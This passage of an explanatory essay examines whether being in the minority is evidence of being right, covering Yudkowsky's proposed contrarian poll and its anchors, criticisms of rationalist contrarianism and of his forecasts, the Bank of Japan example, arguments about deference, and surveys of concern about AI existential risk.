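| Three that measure the same thing | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| Three independent, but the pollster is wrong about one | 8 | 86 | 9% |
| Three independent, but half the habitual dissenters know the expected answers | 73 | 479 | 13% |

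Three independent anchors work well because a habitual dissenter has only a 6.4 percent chance of getting all three right, while a careful one has a 73 percent chance. Still, almost half of the people this selects are habitual dissenters, so a view popular with the group may not be popular with its careful members.

### Are the anchors any good?

Yudkowsky admits that his three anchors have more in common with one another than any of them has with dietary science, one of the subjects he most wanted the poll to help with. A person can reach all three answers through abstract argument and still be bad at judging a clinical trial. People could also pick up the answers together. Yudkowsky had argued for many-worlds and against zombies in blog posts the year before, and a reader who simply trusted him would pass those anchors without working anything out. In either case, the pollster could learn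 little more from three anchors than from one.

Specialists also disagree about two of them. In a 2025 survey of physicists by the journal Nature, only 15 percent favoured many-worlds, according to Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything*. The most popular choice was the Copenhagen interpretation, which grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that almost half of the experimental physicists and 33 percent of the theorists chose it. Among philosophers, 19 percent favour many-worlds and 22 percent favour hidden-variable theories, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics*.

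Gizmodo's *What Percentage of Philosophers Believe in God?* reports that in the 2009 PhilPapers survey, about 52 percent of philosophers said that zombies are either inconceivable or conceivable but impossible, while 23 percent said they are possible. There is more agreement about God. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 67 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19 percent towards theism.

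Many-worlds could be true even though most physicists prefer another interpretation, but a pollster who uses it as an anchor is taking sides in an open dispute. If the pollster is wrong about one anchor in the example, most careful people fail it because they know the right answer. Only 9 percent of those who pass all three are then careful, which is slightly worse than choosing dissenters at random. Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He considered adding more varied anchors, such as the uselessness of Rorschach inkblot tests, but noted that a longer list is more likely to contain an error.

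Yudkowsky's answers on zombies and God are the most common ones among philosophers, so a philosopher can pass these two anchors by sharing those views. Among philosophers, the anchors would therefore partly select for people with mainstream opinions.

A commenter on *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* objected that publishing the anchors encourages "rationalist posers" to give the expected answers. Another replied that one obviously wouldn't poll LessWrong readers. That helps only if the answers haven't spread beyond the site. In the example, if half the habitual dissenters know the expected answers, the careful share falls from 56 to 13 percent. A pollster could keep the anchors secret, but then nobody else could check whether they were right.

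The anchors would also make it hard to settle an argument with the poll, because the results would persuade only people who already accept those anchors. A homeopath could choose different anchors, run the same analysis, and find a group of "correct" contrarians who support homeopathy.

### Has anyone run the poll?

When Yudkowsky proposed the poll in 2009, he had never heard of anyone doing one like it. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* comes close in some ways. Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 philosophers 100 questions, including ones about God, quantum mechanics and zombies, and the results page lists the strongest correlations between answers. But they surveyed only philosophers, mostly about philosophy, so the results can't show what people who pass Yudkowsky's anchors think about diet or cold fusion.

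Patterns in who holds an unpopular opinion can be hard to interpret. The LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* looks at Newcomb's problem, in which you choose whether to take one box or two after a very reliable predictor has filled them according to its forecast of your choice. Yudkowsky favours taking one box, while philosophers more often favour two. The post lists 17 groups of philosophers in which one-boxers were at least as numerous as two-boxers, including virtue ethicists (112 to 100) and philosophers who chose the moral argument as the best argument for God (22 to 12). With so many possible groups to compare, some of these results are probably chance, and even a real correlation wouldn't show which answer is correct.

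Yudkowsky also suggested a smaller poll that would be easier to check. The pollster would ask a thousand economists whether they have a strong opinion on many-worlds, then compare the economic forecasts of those who endorse it with everyone else's. Within a few years, the pollster would know whose forecasts had been more accurate. If the many-worlds economists did no better, the anchor would be useless for choosing economists, even if many-worlds were true. The same check works on Yudkowsky and any other contrarian who makes dated predictions.

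## The charge against rationalists and people worried about AI risk

Critics of the rationalist community say that its members mistake being outnumbered for being right, especially about the danger that AI will wipe out humanity. They accuse rationalists of arguing from unpopularity, attracting people who enjoy dissent, rewarding surprising blog posts over dull correct ones, and following leaders who trust themselves too much against experts. Only the first accusation describes the appeal to the minority. The others concern habits that could produce bad minority opinions without anyone making that argument.

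### Arguing from unpopularity

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and did more than almost anyone to spread the worry about AI, so he is the obvious person to check. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* he wrote that indirect signs of who is right "should be spice, not meat" compared with the arguments themselves. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he rejects arguments of the form "We disagree, therefore I'm right and you're wrong".

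The 2009 post also contains the line "People are crazy, the world is mad". Yudkowsky meant that majorities make serious enough mistakes, for example about diet and religion, that it is worth finding the dissenters who are right. A careless reader could mistake this low opinion of the majority for a reason to believe a minority.

An outside sign that did impress him was a field's experts ignoring their own carefully gathered evidence for decades. His examples included Gary Taubes's attack on dietary science and Hanson's criticism of medical spending. He added that he could not make this argument for his views on AI. The sign also misled him at least once, since by 2017 he counted his support for Taubes's theory of obesity among the contrarian claims on which he had been "badly wrong".

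Ordinary members sometimes come closer to the fallacy. One commenter on *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* (2024), a post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, concedes that the community's contrarians are wrong more often than academics, but thinks their predictions about AI, cryptocurrency and COVID show that they are worth hearing. Another replies that people weren't right about those things because they were contrarian, which seems correct. Someone who took COVID seriously in February 2020 presumably did so because of the case counts, and would have been just as right if everybody had agreed. The list of three successes also leaves out failures, such as Taubes.

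### A taste for dissent

Some members of these groups accuse themselves of liking dissent too much. A commenter on *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* admits to jumping into contrarian ideas because it feels good, then slowly backing out after finding that they are false. Another thinks people close to LessWrong often accept contrarian claims on flimsy evidence. But these are only a few people who chose to comment on one blog post. A proper test would give LessWrong readers and a similar group of non-readers the same questionnaire about their need for uniqueness.

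Self-selection is easier to show among people who worry about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, surveyed before it began, gave an average probability of 50.5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2 percent. Differences in wording and date may explain part of the gap, but people who go to a talk about extinction are likely to be worried already.

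The same thing may happen when people choose careers. A commenter on *Is my view contrarian?* applied Muehlhauser's point about theologians to Muehlhauser's own field. The commenter argued that people who don't fear AI rarely make a career of studying its dangers, so most of the specialists may have believed in the danger before they knew the arguments. Someone objected that parents don't teach their children to fear AI as they teach them religion, and a third person pointed to the *Terminator* films. If the commenter is right, the specialists' agreement is weak evidence for the danger, though not evidence against it.

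### Blogs that reward surprise

The accusation about blogs is better supported. Bentham's Bulldog had taken many contrarian claims seriously, including Hanson's doubts about medicine and the theory that COVID leaked from a laboratory, which he would have backed at 2 to 1. Whenever he read further, he concluded that the contrarian case failed. His explanation is that the contrarian side is more fun to read and write about. He borrows an example from the forecaster Sam Atis. Many of Atis's friends think education has no benefits because they have read a book by the economist Bryan Caplan, but they haven't read the dull literature review that found significant benefits.

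This can mislead a reader even if every blogger is honest. Suppose experts hold 20 views, two of which are wrong. A gifted blogger attacks all 20, and other writers bother to defend only three. A reader who gives up every undefended view loses 17, at least 15 of which are right.

His list of cases is less convincing than his explanation. He chose cases in which he had lost faith, and commenters disputed some of them. One said that Scott Alexander's post against Hanson, which had persuaded him, misrepresented Hanson's position. Another pointed out that $100,000 was wagered on the lab-leak debate, although he had said some of the theory's opponents had no financial stake.

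Any list of current contrarian views also makes contrarians look worse than they are. According to one reply, a contrarian who is right and persuasive wins people over, and the view stops being contrarian. This happened to the view that readers should ignore most small psychology studies. If three of ten contrarian views are true and two of those three become accepted, only one of the remaining eight is true. A critic who counts only those eight will find a success rate of 12.5 percent instead of 30 percent.

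The blogs also helped correct contrarian views. Bentham's Bulldog changed his mind about medicine and COVID partly by reading Alexander. Alexander is one of the community's most popular writers, so its readers evidently also enjoy long rebuttals of contrarians.

### Yudkowsky's forecasts

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022) responded in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, advising readers to give that estimate no more weight than one from any other clever person who had studied the subject for a long time. Garfinkel thinks AI risk deserves extremely serious attention, but he objects to dramatic claims made with too much confidence.

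He considers two of his examples fairly clear. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Another example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers with little computing power finding some key insights and building an AI that rewrote its own code. He thought economic output could then plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. AI has instead advanced through enormous computing power and data, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Hanson did not foresee modern machine learning either.

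Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. A commenter on *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* asked why he would post something he knew to be misleading. The objection is fair if a reader wants to know how often Yudkowsky's forecasts are right. Five bad forecasts would be a terrible record out of six but a good one out of sixty, and Garfinkel doesn't count the rest. The nanotechnology case still matters, because Yudkowsky confidently predicted that a new technology would soon kill everyone, and he now makes the same prediction about AI.

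Some of his mistakes have been in the less dramatic direction. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he mentions a friend who won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster than he expected.

*Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023) is not a fully independent criticism of Yudkowsky or the community. Bentham's Bulldog wrote both it and *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, and its section on forecasts mostly repeats Garfinkel. Its new material is about philosophy. Yudkowsky had argued that anyone who thinks zombies are possible must also think that consciousness has no effect on the physical world. David Chalmers, a leading defender of the zombie argument, replied that he accepts the possibility of zombies without accepting that conclusion.

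Yudkowsky was confident and wrong about what his opponents believe, but he was not in a small minority, since about half of philosophers also deny that zombies are possible. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that Yudkowsky's disagreement with experts is almost no evidence that they are mistaken, but says little about AI, which he considers outside his own expertise.

### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's defence is that a dissenter can have a specific reason to expect an institution to fail. He starts with the stock market, where anyone who spots a mistake in the price of Microsoft shares can make money by trading on it, which corrects the price. He therefore doesn't trust his own judgment over the market's.

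Yudkowsky argues that the Bank of Japan was different. He thought the bank was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars in growth. Outsiders could not correct the mistake because only the bank controls Japan's money supply, and the bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. An error could therefore last for years even if many economists could see it. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson accepts this reasoning and thinks contrarianism can make sense when bad incentives stop an institution from acting on what its own experts know.

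Bad incentives make a mistake possible, but they don't show that the bank made one. To judge that it had, Yudkowsky relied on economics bloggers such as Scott Sumner. He found their argument convincing and had seen some of them make correct predictions. As a test of that argument, he reported that real growth, which had been negative, rose to 2.3 percent after the bank began printing far more money in 2013.

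Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked this against government data. Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2 percent that year, with no clear change in the trend afterwards, and inflation did not settle at the bank's 2 percent target. Gertler (2017), in *Rethinking the Power of Forward Guidance*, also found that the results differed from conventional predictions.

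Barnett doesn't say the bank was wrong to print money, and the policy may have done some good. Growth in the working-age population was slowing, which could have hidden a benefit. A defender could also say that, with inflation so low, the bank never really carried out the policy Yudkowsky wanted. But then his prediction is untested, even though he presented it as confirmed.

The case is also a poor example of lonely dissent, because Yudkowsky disagreed with one committee at the bank and a good part of the economics profession shared his view. He himself notes that Nobel laureates had criticised the bank, that Ben Bernanke had written about its mistakes, and that Japanese governments had pressed it to change course.

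His other example is easier to judge. His wife had severe winter depression, and the usual small treatment lamp had not helped, so he put up 130 bright bulbs for about $600. He had found no published study of the idea. She improved over two winters. One patient without a comparison can't show that the treatment works in general, and he says he would be somewhat surprised if it worked reliably. But he could try it cheaply without first deciding whether he was smarter than doctors.

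### How far to defer

Yudkowsky wrote the book against what he calls modest epistemology, in which people distrust their own judgment because others disagree. The software developer Hal Finney, whom he quotes, proposed to follow the average opinion of humanity on most issues unless he had good and convincing reasons not to. Another argument for modesty is that two people who disagree can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them reasons better. If you decide that someone's standards are poor because they deny what you believe, they can decide the same about you. Gregory Lewis, a member of the effective altruism movement, published a long defence of modesty in the same month as Yudkowsky's chapter. He holds that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of anyone equally well placed to judge.

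Nick Beckstead's 2013 essay *Common Sense as a Prior* leaves more room for dissent. As Muehlhauser summarises it in *Is my view contrarian?*, you should start from what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. You choose these people by signs of good judgment that many people would accept, such as academic or business success. A dissenter with unusual evidence can pass this test, but has to guess how the group would react to it, and can easily imagine them agreeing.

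Yudkowsky's method has a similar weakness. Almost every institution has some bad incentives, so a dissenter can point to them whenever it is convenient. But deferring to the majority can also mislead. Yudkowsky writes that almost nobody worked on AI alignment before 2015. He describes alignment as understanding how to design AI systems and goals that remain safe as the systems become more capable. A modest person might have inferred that there was no useful work to do. Researchers have since taken an interest, so their earlier absence was a poor guide to whether the work was useful.

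In a passage quoted in *contra yudkowsky on epistemic conduct for author criticism*, Yudkowsky also suspects that modesty is popular partly because of feelings about status and self-doubt. Like the claim that dissenters only want to feel special, this is a guess about people's motives, and neither guess settles who is right.

None of these writers treats unpopularity as evidence for a view. Finney, Lewis and Beckstead normally count other people's disagreement as evidence against a view. Yudkowsky gives it a lot of weight where an institution works well, as the stock market does, and little weight where it doesn't.

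### Is the worry still unusual?

In 2014, Muehlhauser was unsure whether his view of AI was contrarian. He thought that advanced AI would most likely turn out extremely badly, while a survey of the 100 most cited authors in AI suggested that they were less pessimistic. But he thought most of these researchers knew current methods well and had given little thought to long-term effects. The people who had studied those effects had no standard credential and no special record of forecasting them. Müller and Bostrom, who ran the survey in 2012 and 2013, wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that some people ignored the issue or considered it science fiction.

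*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, from November 2026, says the question has moved from the margins to the mainstream of scientific and policy debate. It still relies on the 2023 survey for the views of AI researchers. It also put the question to 241 language models, but their answers are far from 241 independent opinions because the models learned from overlapping human writing.

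More recent surveys cover what worries specialists most. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes one by University College London, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover the American public.

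| Population | Date | Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| 3,718 AI researchers | Published 2025 | Biggest worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk | Karanam |
| 272 AI experts | Published 2026 | Three biggest worries for 2025–2030 | Weapons and cyberattacks came top, with 26.8% | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
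| American liberals | 2023 and 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42%, then 61% | YouGov |
| American conservatives | 2023 and 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 45%, then 44% | YouGov |
| American adults | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University |

The two surveys of researchers look contradictory mainly because they asked different questions. A researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still name misinformation as the biggest worry. Even the most common answer in the London survey, malicious use, came from only 10.6 percent of researchers.

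The 2023 survey also has problems. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the perspective of people who fear extinction. He declined to answer them. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question about extinction gave similar results, with a median of 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the other. This addresses the wording of that question, but sceptics like Dietterich may still have stayed away. Of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited, 2,778 (14 percent) took part.

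Public concern is broad but not very specific. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. But 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI systems acting on their own.

Whether the worry is a minority view therefore depends on the strength of the claim. Most American adults have some concern about human survival, and half of the researchers who answered in 2023 put the risk at 5 percent or more. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is much rarer. The researchers' mean answer was 16.2 percent, so no more than about 17 percent of them could have answered 95 percent or higher.

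### If rarity had been the reason

Anyone who took the rarity of this worry as evidence for it should have become less confident as it spread. In the earlier example of 100 claims where unpopularity was evidence of truth, the likelihood ratio was 1.6 for unpopularity and 0.4 for popularity. An otherwise undecided person would give an unpopular claim a 62 percent chance of being true, and would have to lower that to 29 percent once the claim became popular. New evidence about AI could outweigh that drop, but the person should still include the drop in their estimate.

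Yudkowsky instead became more pessimistic. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 percent in the early 2010s, and he was nearly certain by 2022, when far more people shared the worry. One would expect this if he relied on arguments, good or bad, and not on being outnumbered.

The same point holds for political groups in the YouGov figures. Between 2023 and 2026, worry went from a minority view to a majority view among liberals but remained a minority view among conservatives. Both groups face the same AI systems, so the danger can't have shrunk for liberals and not for conservatives.

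People who dismiss the worry as fringe make the opposite mistake. Karanam says talk of existential risk was once a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology" and offers the 3 percent figure as a corrective to media hype. She also says that the researchers' answers are valuable as a record of what they worry about, not as predictions. A reader who takes the figure to mean that the risk is small is making an ad populum argument with the wrong number. Expert agreement would be better evidence if the experts had a good record on such questions, but Muehlhauser doubts that they do, and his doubt applies to optimists as much as to pessimists. Anyone who dismissed the worry in 2014 because of public opinion would now have to explain away the 73 percent.

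Sceptics can also cast themselves as a brave minority. Only 25 percent of American adults told Quinnipiac that they were not so concerned or not concerned at all, so a sceptic can claim to be resisting a national panic. The same sceptic can cite the London survey to claim that most researchers agree. Neither survey is evidence that people will be able to control very capable AI systems. Pointing out a flaw in the argument that people won't would better support the sceptic's case.
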